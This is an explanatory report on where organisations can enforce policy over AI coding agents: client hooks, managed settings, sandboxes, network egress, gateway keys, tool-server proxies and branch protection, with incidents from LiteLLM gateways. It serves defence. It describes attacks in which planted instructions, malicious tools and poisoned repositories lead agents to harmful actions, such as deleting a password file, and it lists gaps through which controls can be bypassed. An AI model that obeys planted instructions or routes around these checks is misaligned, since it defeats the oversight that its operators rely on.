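All 1,865 comparisons in each run matched, including the reasons for each decision and the audit record. This is not very surprising, because every check consulted the same decision point. A firm that writes separate rules for Claude Code and Cursor has no guarantee that the two will produce matching decisions.

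A check can't carry a case if it can't pass on something the case contains, such as a credential's expiry date. The hook couldn't carry 77% of the cases, mostly because of how Shaw configured the test. The test software presented every tool as if it belonged to a tool server, although the hook can work out a file path or web address for a coding agent's own tools. Without the cases lost to this configuration, the hook's limits affect about 21% of the total, much the same as for the gateway and the proxy. Shaw based this split on reading the source code and didn't run the missing cases.

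If a request reaches Oathpost's decision point without a destination, a rule that restricts destinations counts as "not applicable" and can't block the call. A firm could then have a list of permitted destinations, a working gateway and a full log, and still not control where its agents connect.

The defect affected five cases that contained an unusual but valid value. The hook measured the size of each call before consulting the decision point. It couldn't process the value, so it treated the call as too large and never requested a decision. In a session set to fail closed, the hook refused the call but recorded no decision. In a session set to fail open, it gave no verdict and only added one to a count of missing records. Oathpost fails open by default, even for rules that an administrator has switched from observing to enforcing.

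When a hook is silent, the client's own permission process still applies, so a developer who had kept approval prompts on might have had the chance to refuse the call. Shaw tested this defect with a simulated decision point and no real coding agent, so the test doesn't show whether the calls would have run.

Shaw also broke the checks on purpose. When a check dropped a call's arguments before requesting a decision, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases. In those cases, the fault showed up only when the original request was compared with the one the decision point received. An assessor who looked only at outcomes could approve a check that loses arguments, and not discover the problem until a new rule depended on one of them.

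One person built the system, the cases and the tests, so the percentages don't describe other products. The times come from a single laptop, and the figure for the hook leaves out the time a coding agent needs to start it. Still, at about 44 milliseconds per decision, checking 100 tool calls would take less than five seconds, so speed alone is a poor reason to leave the checks out.

A hook's presence in a list of installed software doesn't confirm that it works. The example firm should have each client send an action that the policy must refuse, as Toyoda and colleagues did before each of their runs, and check for both the refusal and the record. It should then repeat the test with the hook's script missing.

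### Managed settings in Claude Code

Managed settings remove much of a user's control over one client. Anthropic gives them precedence over the user's files, the project's files and anything typed when the program starts, though in a few cases a user's stricter value still applies. Administrators can use managed settings to forbid access to certain files, disable the mode that skips approval prompts, limit tool servers and require developers to log in to a particular organisation. At the example firm, the login requirement would stop a new employee from unknowingly using a personal account in Claude Code.

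Developers can add their own entries to some lists, such as the list of permitted commands, unless the administrator also locks those lists. They can't remove the administrator's entries.

How easily a user can change these settings depends on how the firm delivers them. Administrators can put them in a protected system directory or in the operating system's policy store, where changing them requires administrator rights. A developer with those rights can still edit them, although device-management software can restore the originals on a schedule. Anthropic warns that users can write to one location in the Windows registry without administrator rights, and advises firms to treat it as "a convenience default rather than an enforcement channel".

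Organisations can also deliver the settings from Anthropic's servers, without device-management software. Anthropic calls this method "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and says a user on an unmanaged device can bypass it without administrator rights. Claude Code fetches the settings when it starts and every hour after that. The table shows the usual behaviour at startup.

| What happens to the fetch | Default | With the fail-closed option |
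|---|---|---|
| It succeeds | The settings apply | The settings apply |
| It fails, but an earlier copy exists | Most of the earlier copy applies | Claude Code exits |
| It fails, and there is no earlier copy | Claude Code continues without the server's settings and warns the user in interactive sessions | Claude Code exits |
| Claude Code skips it | The session starts without a fetch | The session starts without a fetch |

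For some company logins, Anthropic can require the settings to load before a session starts, whichever option the organisation chose. On a first launch without that requirement, the session may run briefly before they load.

The last row matters most to a firm with a gateway. Claude Code doesn't fetch server-delivered settings if the user's command shell sets an endpoint address other than Anthropic's or selects another provider. A developer at the example firm who follows instructions and sets the gateway's address in the shell will therefore stop the firm's settings from arriving. The fail-closed option doesn't help, because it applies only to sessions that attempt a fetch. Anthropic advises organisations to put the settings on the device instead. Organisations that run Anthropic's own gateway software can have the gateway deliver the settings, and the client then exits if it can't reach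 the gateway at startup.

Server-delivered settings also depend on the login account. A session receives the settings of the organisation that owns the credential, so a developer who logs in with a personal account doesn't receive the firm's settings.

### When one policy displaces another

If a laptop receives managed settings by more than one route, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of the others. Anthropic ranks server-delivered settings first. Suppose the firm has put a strict file with 30 rules on every laptop, and someone later adds a single rule through Anthropic's website. Claude Code would apply the new rule on laptops that fetch it and ignore most of the 30. It shows no warning, although its status page lists the sources it skipped. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead.

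A policy on the user's device also doesn't cover every type of session. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, normally reads the device's policy, but the policy isn't present if the organisation makes Cowork run inside a full virtual machine. An organisation that isolates an agent more strongly in this way could therefore lose its rules about what the agent may do. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read the device's policy either, so Anthropic advises organisations that use them to configure server-delivered settings as well.

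Anthropic has tried to make Claude Code fail safely when the policy itself contains errors. If a managed file isn't valid, Claude Code doesn't start. If it can't read a list of forbidden actions, it also withholds the permissions that appear beside that list. For a few settings, an error removes the restriction instead. For example, Claude Code ignores an invalid minimum version number so that a typo can't lock everyone out. If the operating system denies Claude Code access to the policy file and no other managed policy is available, the session starts without that file's rules.

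### Equivalents from other vendors

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a similar division in Codex between requirements, which users can't override, and managed defaults, which they can change until Codex next starts. In the version available in June 2026, Codex applied requirements from OpenAI's servers on a "best-effort" basis. If it couldn't fetch them and had no valid saved copy, it continued without them.

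Codex combines its policy sources setting by setting, so a local file can fill gaps in the cloud policy, and one extra rule doesn't displace a whole file. But Codex doesn't distribute the scripts that managed hooks run, so administrators must deliver them separately. On Windows, a rule against reading certain files covers Codex's own file tools but not the shell commands it starts, so a password file that the policy protects on a Mac can still be readable on a Windows laptop.

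Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* describes rules set from a central console that users can't override locally, a firmer option than Google's system-wide file. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes settings kept in a file that only administrators can write, and recommends a device-management profile for controls over accounts, logins and versions.

A vendor's settings don't apply when the user switches to another program, however well the vendor protects them. Anthropic acknowledges that its managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so a firm with four approved clients needs a separate policy for each.

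### Software allowlists and administrator rights

A software allowlist is a list of the only programs that the operating system will start. It can close the gap that managed settings leave, because the operating system can block an unapproved client from any vendor. This works only if the user doesn't have administrator rights, because an administrator could change the list.

The operating system checks which program is starting but not its settings, so an approved copy of Claude Code would still start with the wrong endpoint address. The firm therefore needs managed settings as well. An allowlist can also miss an agent that runs inside an approved program. If developers are allowed to use Python, they may be able to run a home-made agent in it. An approved editor can load an extension that contains another vendor's agent, and an approved browser can open any chatbot that the network doesn't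 block. Administrators can restrict scripts and extensions too, but this interferes with more of people's ordinary work.

These restrictions affect developers most, because they often need new software. If each of the firm's 200 developers asks for one new program a month and each review takes 30 minutes, that adds up to 100 hours of reviews a month. The firm might exempt developers to save that time, but developers are also the employees most likely to run agents. At the Australian infrastructure operators, some administrators used the same freedom to deploy unapproved tools.

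Users without administrator rights on Windows may still have them in WSL, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. Anthropic notes that users can write to the WSL directory where Claude Code looks for its policy file. Claude Code in WSL also doesn't read the Windows policy by default, so an administrator has to extend that policy to cover it. According to Anthropic, security software on Windows can't observe programs running in WSL. Anthropic's desktop app turns off WSL sessions by default on devices it recognises as managed, which seems sensible.

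### Enforcement by the operating system

A rule about a tool call depends on what the call appears to do. If an administrator blocks Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages but allows shell commands, a command can still download the same page. Claude Code can prevent this with a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files and web domains that the agent's commands can reach.

According to Anthropic's *sandbox environments* guide, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the client's own tools, tool servers or hooks. To put those behind the same boundary, an organisation has to run the whole client inside an isolated environment.

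Fixed limits can't always separate a harmful action from a necessary one, since most coding tasks involve writing files and running programs. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tried to make that judgement one action at a time. AgentBouncer pauses each system call from an agent's tools and allows or denies it before the kernel acts. System calls are the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a server.

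AgentBouncer settles most requests with a fixed list of 60 permissions. For the rest, a language model judges whether the request is necessary and safe, based on the user's task, the agent's stated reason and the tool call. AgentBouncer stores these answers and reuses them during the same task. On average, a task needed 28,167 decisions, and 7.8 of them went to the model. Joos and Pradel calculate that without the fixed list and stored answers, the model would have needed 25.5 hours per task.

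The researchers tested the control on 340 attacks while an agent fixed real software bugs. The attacks combined 85 harmful goals with four routes: an instruction planted in the prompt, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| Fixed rules about tool calls (AgentSpec) | 28.82% | 63.53% |
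| Model that classifies each tool call (Llama Guard) | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| Monitor that stops a process after a harmful event (AgentSentinel) | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer with only its fixed list | 0% | 8.24% |

In the last row, the fixed list was strict enough to stop every attack, but it also stopped most of the work.

In one attack, a malicious tool checked a software patch, as described, but also deleted a file of password data. The tool's name and arguments looked harmless, so a hook that received only those would have had no basis for blocking the call. AgentBouncer denied the deletion and let the rest of the tool run. AgentSentinel stopped the process too late to save the file. In total, 24 attacks took full effect even though AgentSentinel ended the process responsible.

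Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer involved a step that wasn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Joos and Pradel tested one agent program and 17 kinds of attack, so the success rate could differ for other programs or attacks.

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task. For a developer at the example firm who gives an agent 20 tasks a day, that comes to about 16 minutes and 7 cents a day. The money is trivial, but the delay might matter if the developer waits for each task to finish and already finds the firm's other controls a burden.

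### Enforcement against the user

Joos and Pradel assume that the user is trustworthy and that nobody has modified the agent program. Their results show how well AgentBouncer restrains a misbehaving agent, but not what happens when a person starts a different agent that it doesn't supervise. The same applies to ActPlane, the kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested.

To stop the user from bypassing such a control, an administrator would have to apply it to every program the user can start. That is possible for simple rules, such as a ban on reading a folder of customer records. It would be much harder for AgentBouncer, because its model relies on a description of the task to judge what is necessary, and there is no such description when a person opens an editor and starts typing.

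The stronger controls need a managed device, one whose settings and software the firm's administrators control. The firm can't enforce an allowlist or protect a settings file on an employee's personal computer unless the employee lets the firm manage it. Server-delivered settings can reach a personal computer if the employee logs in to Claude Code with a company account, but there they mainly guard against accidents.

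## Which controls away from the user's machine hold?

Checks at a protected resource, such as a database or a code repository, hold best, because an agent needs the resource whichever AI client, model or computer the user chooses. Network rules hold only for computers whose traffic crosses the organisation's network. Keeping provider keys on the gateway protects the organisation's account but doesn't affect personal accounts. A provider's checks no longer apply when the user moves to another provider.

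### Forced egress

A firewall can implement forced egress with a list of approved destinations. If the imaginary firm of 1,000 people approved its gateway and no other AI service, a developer in the office who entered another provider's address would get a connection error. A newly installed editor would get the same error, because the firewall doesn't depend on any program's settings.

In the experiment by Toyoda and colleagues, the network blocked both direct connections, which is good evidence that the mechanism works. But a firewall blocks a connection without making a decision about the action behind it, so the gateway's log has no entry for the attempt. The firm would need the firewall's own log to find out which laptops had tried to connect elsewhere.

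The list of approved destinations is hard to keep short. Claude Code sends version checks and downloads directly to Anthropic even when a gateway carries its model requests, so the network has to allow some of Anthropic's domains unless the firm turns the optional traffic off. The client's check for fast mode goes to the Anthropic server that answers model requests. A firewall that filters only by server name can't allow the check and block model requests, so the firm would have to give up fast mode or decrypt the traffic.

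Cloud platforms cause a similar problem. If the firm allows every address on a platform because its own servers run there, it probably also allows access to the models the platform sells.

Forced egress also depends on where the laptop is. At home, it works only if the laptop sends all its traffic through the firm's network, usually over a permanent encrypted connection that the user can't turn off. The firm has to manage the laptop to set this up. A phone on mobile data doesn't use the firm's network.

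### Account restrictions

A firm may want staff to use Claude or ChatGPT, but only through the company's account. A firewall can't enforce this by itself, because personal and company accounts use the same servers. With account restrictions, the firm's web proxy, a server that handles outbound web traffic, adds a line to each request listing the organisations the firm permits. The provider refuses the request if the user's account belongs to any other organisation.

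Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes this feature for companies. It covers the website, the desktop app, API keys and login tokens. A similar feature for government agencies explicitly includes Claude Code. The company feature should therefore stop the new employee who logs in to Claude Code with a personal account on the example firm's network, even if nobody has configured the client on that laptop.

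The restriction applies only to requests that arrive with the added line. If the proxy stops adding it, requests go through unrestricted and staff would notice nothing. Anthropic rejects requests in which the line is malformed. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, the guide for government agencies, also warns that the proxy must replace any such line the client sent instead of adding a second one. Ordinary traffic works either way, so a proxy with this mistake can appear to be working. Anthropic suggests testing the setup by temporarily permitting only an organisation the agency doesn't own and confirming that the agency's own users can't sign in.

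The proxy can't add a line to an encrypted request, so it has to decrypt the traffic, change it and encrypt it again. Laptops accept this only if they trust a certificate that the firm has installed. The firm can then read everything its staff send to the provider, which is a large intrusion for a control that only has to check which account they use.

Some apps reject the firm's certificate. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps accept only certificates on a built-in list (certificate pinning), so the firm has to add its own through device-management software. It could instead block the apps' servers, but that would also lock out employees with company accounts.

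ChatGPT also works without an account, and account restrictions don't cover this use, so OpenAI tells administrators to block it separately. OpenAI's instructions apply the added line only to the ChatGPT website's address, so administrators would presumably need another control for a coding tool that uses OpenAI's developer service with a personal key.

Each account restriction also covers only one provider. If the firm restricts Claude and ChatGPT but leaves the rest of the internet open, an employee can use a third chatbot or a relay. Forced egress can block both in the office. Neither control affects a device off the network, and Anthropic advises agencies to combine its account restrictions with controls that keep managed devices' traffic on the proxy.

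### Keeping provider keys on the gateway

A provider answers a request only if it includes a valid credential. An organisation can store the provider's key on its gateway and give each developer a separate key that only the gateway accepts. The gateway checks the developer's key, applies the organisation's rules on access and budgets, and forwards the request with the provider's key. If the developer points the client directly at the provider, the request fails because the provider doesn't recognise the developer's key.

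Unlike forced egress, this works at home and on personal computers, because it depends on who holds the key. It also covers every editor. Anthropic recommends a separate key for each developer, so that the firm can link usage to a person and revoke a departing developer's access without affecting anyone else. Managed settings can include a command that fetches the right key for each machine. Claude Code then skips its login screen, removing the most likely way for a new employee to end up on a personal account.

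The firm can't add a login requirement as a second layer on top of gateway keys. If its managed settings require developers to log in to a particular Anthropic organisation, Claude Code rejects gateway keys at startup, so using both controls would lock every developer out.

Credential control works only if no usable provider key exists outside the gateway. The firm has to revoke the keys it issued before it had a gateway, including any that developers have saved in scripts. Automated jobs can bring the problem back. Anthropic's own gateway requires a person to approve each sign-in through a browser, so an overnight code test can't use it, and Anthropic tells organisations to connect such jobs directly to the provider. Anyone who can read the credentials for those jobs can then reach the firm's account without going through the gateway. Many other gateways can issue a key to an automated job,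 so its requests are still logged.

The provider receives every employee's requests under one shared credential, so suspending that credential over one person's misuse would cut off everyone at the firm. The gateway's log would be the main way to find out who was responsible.

The largest gap in credential control is the personal account. A developer who pays for their own subscription has a valid credential that the firm didn't issue and can't revoke. Credential control therefore protects the firm's budget and its contract with the provider, but it doesn't stop developers from sending customer records through another account.

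### What the provider can enforce

A provider enforces its classifiers, spending limits and account suspensions on its own servers, so an employee can't turn them off from a laptop. They apply to the account, so they still cover a developer who changes editors but keeps the same account.

These checks enforce the provider's rules more than those of the firm using the tool. A classifier that looks for attempts to write malware isn't designed to stop a prompt that contains customer records, because sending the records breaks the firm's policy but not necessarily the provider's.

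Customers can set some account rules themselves. With the feature described in OpenAI's *IP Allowlisting for ChatGPT*, a company's workspace loads new data only for requests from approved network addresses, though employees elsewhere can still sign in. This complements account restrictions, which keep other accounts off the firm's network. Neither control stops an employee from using a personal account on a home computer.

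A provider could also limit which AI clients may use an account, to stop a developer from connecting an unapproved editor to the firm's subscription. But a server often has to identify a client by the information it sends, which another program can copy. Such a limit would probably work well against accidental use and less well against a determined user.

Providers have more control when the agent runs on their servers. Toyoda and colleagues describe two such Microsoft products. Microsoft Foundry checks tool calls and their results inside its agent service, and Agent 365 sends calls to registered tool servers through a gateway that applies policy. Changing a laptop's settings doesn't remove these checks from an agent in Microsoft's cloud, but the checks don't cover unregistered tool servers or a different agent that the employee starts on the laptop.

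OpenAI, which provides the AI tools its own developers use, reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with most of the remainder in custom or local set-ups. Most firms don't run the servers that answer their developers' requests, so they would struggle to do the same.

Switching to another provider or a local model ends all of these checks at once. A new provider may have good checks, but the firm didn't choose them and has no contract that covers them.

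### Tool servers that accept only the proxy

A protected resource can refuse requests that haven't gone through the right check. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a protocol that does this for MCP tool servers. A proxy between agents and tool servers checks every call against a mandate, a digitally signed document that sets out what an agent may do, for whom and until when.

The tool servers accept sessions only from the proxy. They enforce this with mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side proves its identity with a certificate. An agent that contacts a tool server directly can't present the proxy's certificate, so the session never starts.

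Each permission in a mandate names a tool, sets limits on its arguments, and may include a quota. It also states whether the call can run automatically, needs a person's confirmation or is forbidden. For each call, the proxy reaches one of three decisions:

- It permits the call if a valid permission covers it and allows it to run automatically.
- It asks a person if a valid permission covers the call but requires confirmation.
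- It denies the call in every other case, including when the mandate has expired or doesn't mention the tool.

No language model takes part in the decision. The proxy also refuses calls if its list of revoked mandates is too old, so a cancelled mandate can't stay in use just because the proxy has lost contact with the source of that list.

Suppose the example firm puts its customer database behind such a tool server. A developer's agent has a mandate that lets it read up to 200 records a day automatically and change a record after a manager confirms. The proxy permits a request to read 20 records, holds a request to change one until the manager confirms, and refuses a request to delete one because the mandate doesn't mention deletion. The developer then switches to another editor with a local model and enters the tool server's own address. The tool server refuses the connection, and the agent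 can't reach the database until the developer reconnects the agent to the proxy.

Racioppi writes that an organisation can add the Mandato proxy by changing an endpoint address, without changing the agent. The firm's gateway for model requests depends on the same kind of setting. Both addresses are equally easy to remove, but a developer who removes the gateway's can still get answers from a model elsewhere, while one who removes the proxy's loses access to the database and gains nothing.

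Racioppi claims that agents can't route around the proxy and that its log is complete. Both claims hold only for resources that agents can't reach any other way. If the developer also has a password for the database, an agent can use it in a shell command without contacting the tool server. Mandato also can't control tools that run on the laptop, such as a file editor, because the user can start those without a certificate from the firm.

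A call can meet every condition and still be a bad idea. An agent that follows a planted instruction can do anything its mandate permits, so Racioppi recommends narrow permissions and quotas. Mandato is still under construction and Racioppi reports no measurements, so the case for it rests on its design so far. The planned evaluation sets a target of no more than 5% added delay for most automatic calls and requires a log entry for every call that reaches a tool server, even when parts of the system fail.

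### Reviewed changes to code

Many software teams already use a simpler resource-side control. Code-hosting services such as GitHub let a team protect a branch, which is a named version of the code. If the team protects the main branch, the server can refuse any change that a second person hasn't approved. The server applies the rule when the change arrives, so the rule applies whether the developer wrote the code by hand, used Claude Code through the gateway or ran a local model at home.

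If a code review rule exempts repository administrators, it also exempts an agent with an administrator's credential. If an agent submits changes under its own account, the developer who started it may count as the required second reviewer, and nobody else will have looked at the code. A firm can prevent this by requiring approval from someone who didn't start the agent. Reviewers can also approve changes too quickly, particularly when agents produce more code than people have time to read.

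Branch protection controls only what enters the main branch. A developer who has downloaded the code can still give it to any model, and an agent can still run a harmful command on the developer's laptop before it submits anything.

### Checking the device as well as the person

A resource that accepts an employee's password will accept it from a home computer too. Tallam describes how some organisations dealt with this before agents existed. Under the older model, they trusted any request from inside the office network. Google's BeyondCorp approach moved the access decision to a proxy that checks the user's identity and the state of the device for each request. NIST's later guidance on "zero trust" generalised the principle that a request should not be trusted merely because of where it comes from.

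If the example firm's code repository and database accepted only managed devices, an employee couldn't connect a home agent to them directly. Any computer that reached them would also have the firm's managed settings, so the firm could combine this restriction with the on-device controls. But it would have to give every contractor and remote worker a managed device, or make exceptions that weaken the restriction.

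### The placements compared

The table shows whether each control still works after each of four changes. "Partly holds" means that the control covers only some accounts, providers or actions. The on-device rows apply when the user has no administrator rights, and the forced-egress row applies when the firm's laptops always send their traffic through its network.

| Placement | New address | New editor | Local model | Personal device |
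|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own client settings | Partly holds (partly measured) | Fails | Partly holds | Fails |
| Managed settings on the device | Holds | Fails | Partly holds | Fails |
| Software allowlist | Fails | Holds | Partly holds | Fails |
| Kernel rules for every program | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Forced egress | Holds (measured) | Holds | Partly holds | Fails |
| Account restrictions | Partly holds | Partly holds | Fails | Fails |
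| Provider keys only on the gateway | Partly holds | Partly holds | Fails | Partly holds |
| Provider's own checks | Partly holds | Partly holds | Fails | Partly holds |
| Protected resource | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Experiments support only the two marked cells, and neither experiment involved people trying to get their work done. For one cell, Toyoda and colleagues tested forced egress with scripted connections on Linux servers. For the other, Fu and colleagues tested agents' automatic checks but not approval by a person. The remaining 34 cells come from vendors' documentation and from reasoning about which path a request takes.

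The control in the last row is weaker than it looks, because the controls in the table protect different things. A database can reject a harmful change from any agent, but it can't stop an employee from pasting a customer's address into a chatbot. Forced egress can block that pasting on a work laptop, but not a harmful change to a database the laptop is allowed to reach. A firm worried about both risks needs at least two of the controls.

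Only the control in the bottom row holds fully on a personal device. Credentials and provider checks hold partly, because an employee who uses the firm's account at home still needs the firm's key and is subject to the provider's rules.

### Applying the controls at the example firm

In the hypothetical week, the gateway handled 82,000 of the staff's 150,000 requests to AI models, or 55%. Another 18,000 went directly to the provider on the firm's account, 40,000 through personal accounts, and 10,000 to local models.

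The firm first revokes every provider key outside the gateway, so the 18,000 direct requests fail. If the developers who sent them go back to the gateway, it handles 100,000 of the 150,000 requests, or 67%.

Next, the firm routes all traffic from its laptops through its own network (forced egress) and adds account restrictions. Suppose 30,000 of the 40,000 personal-account requests came from those laptops. After the change, 15,000 of them move to the gateway, 10,000 move to phones and home computers, and 5,000 no longer happen. The gateway then handles 115,000 of 145,000 requests, or 79%.

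That leaves 20,000 requests on personal devices and 10,000 to local models. Stricter network rules wouldn't affect either group. The firm could reduce local use with a software allowlist, or by offering an open-weight model on its own server. It could also protect its main code branch and put its customer database behind a proxy like Mandato's. Those two steps would leave the gateway's share at 79%, but they would limit the damage an agent could do with the other 30,000 requests.

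The firm would probably do best to start with keys, branch protection and the database. These controls work wherever people are, and none of them requires the firm to decrypt its employees' traffic. Forced egress takes more work, because someone has to maintain the list of destinations and deal with each tool that stops working. It is worth that work mainly if staff handle data that must not reach an outside provider.

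### When attackers target the gateway

A central gateway concentrates valuable assets in one place because it holds the provider's key, reads every prompt and may store them all. If it stops working and direct routes are closed, nobody can use the approved models. The events of 2026 show that the danger is real, particularly for organisations that host LiteLLM.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the two malicious versions from March were available for about 40 minutes and searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. Organisations that ran the project's official packaged server weren't affected, because it pinned its components to specific versions.

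In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the server of LiteLLM, an AI gateway. According to CIRCL's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the flaw let an attacker read the gateway's database and access the credentials it manages. By August, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) had described attacks in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

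Many gateways were also poorly protected. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned about 3,000 publicly accessible LiteLLM servers and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Shriki also found that someone with access could take full control of the server through a feature that lets administrators write their own safety checks. The scan covered only public servers, so it provides little evidence about gateways on firms' internal networks.

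The largest incident came in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing a master key in May. It removed the file but never revoked the key. An attacker used the key to reach the project's code and released another malicious version, which was downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen cloud credentials. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so probably far fewer than 49,000 organisations were affected.

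A gateway can also fail without an intruder. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, looked for cases in which a gateway checks one thing and forwards another. When a request exceeded agentgateway's memory limit, the gateway applied some policies only to the beginning but forwarded the whole request. It could also apply one tool server's lenient policy to a session with a different, restricted server. The developers fixed both defects in version 1.4.0. Even in that version, a deny rule that fails to run doesn't block the request, so the documentation recommends allow rules where a failure must block it.

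These cases support running a gateway carefully more than they support having none. Without a gateway, the firm might have provider keys on 200 developers' laptops, and the March malware was designed to steal credentials from any machine that installed it. A gateway reduces this to one server to protect and one provider key to replace, but a break-in there would do much more harm because the intruder could read everyone's prompts.

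The example firm can reduce that harm by keeping the gateway off the public internet, installing only versions it has tested, and setting a spending limit with the provider. It can also store less data. Mandato's log can replace sensitive values with cryptographic fingerprints, so an auditor can confirm a value later without the firm keeping a readable copy. A filter for customer records still has to read each prompt, but the firm doesn't have to keep the text for long.

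A second server can keep the service running when the first one fails. Claude Code also retries a failed request up to ten times, waiting longer each time, which reduces the effect of short interruptions. But a second server doesn't protect against theft if both servers hold the same key.

Resource-side checks can have the same weakness. If every tool server trusts Mandato's proxy, an intruder who takes over the proxy could use all the servers. Racioppi doesn't list this among the threats Mandato is designed to resist. The database should therefore enforce some limits of its own, even on the proxy, such as a ban on deleting whole tables.

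### Data that has already been copied

Once a developer has copied customer records to a laptop, the database can't retrieve them or control where an agent sends them.

Tallam proposes rules that take earlier actions into account. For example, an agent that has read confidential material could lose permission to send anything outside the organisation for the rest of the session. This would catch a leak made up of two steps that are each allowed on their own. But it works only while the agent stays connected to the system that recorded the first step. If the developer opens the copied file in an unconnected editor, no rule applies to the second step.

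The firm can still limit how much anyone copies. If the database contains 50,000 customers, an agent held to the daily quota of 200 records would need 250 days to copy them all, and the log would show a steady pattern of reading long before then. The quota does little to protect the few customers whose records the developer copies on the first day. For the import script, the firm could give the developer invented customer records for testing, so no real ones need to leave the database.
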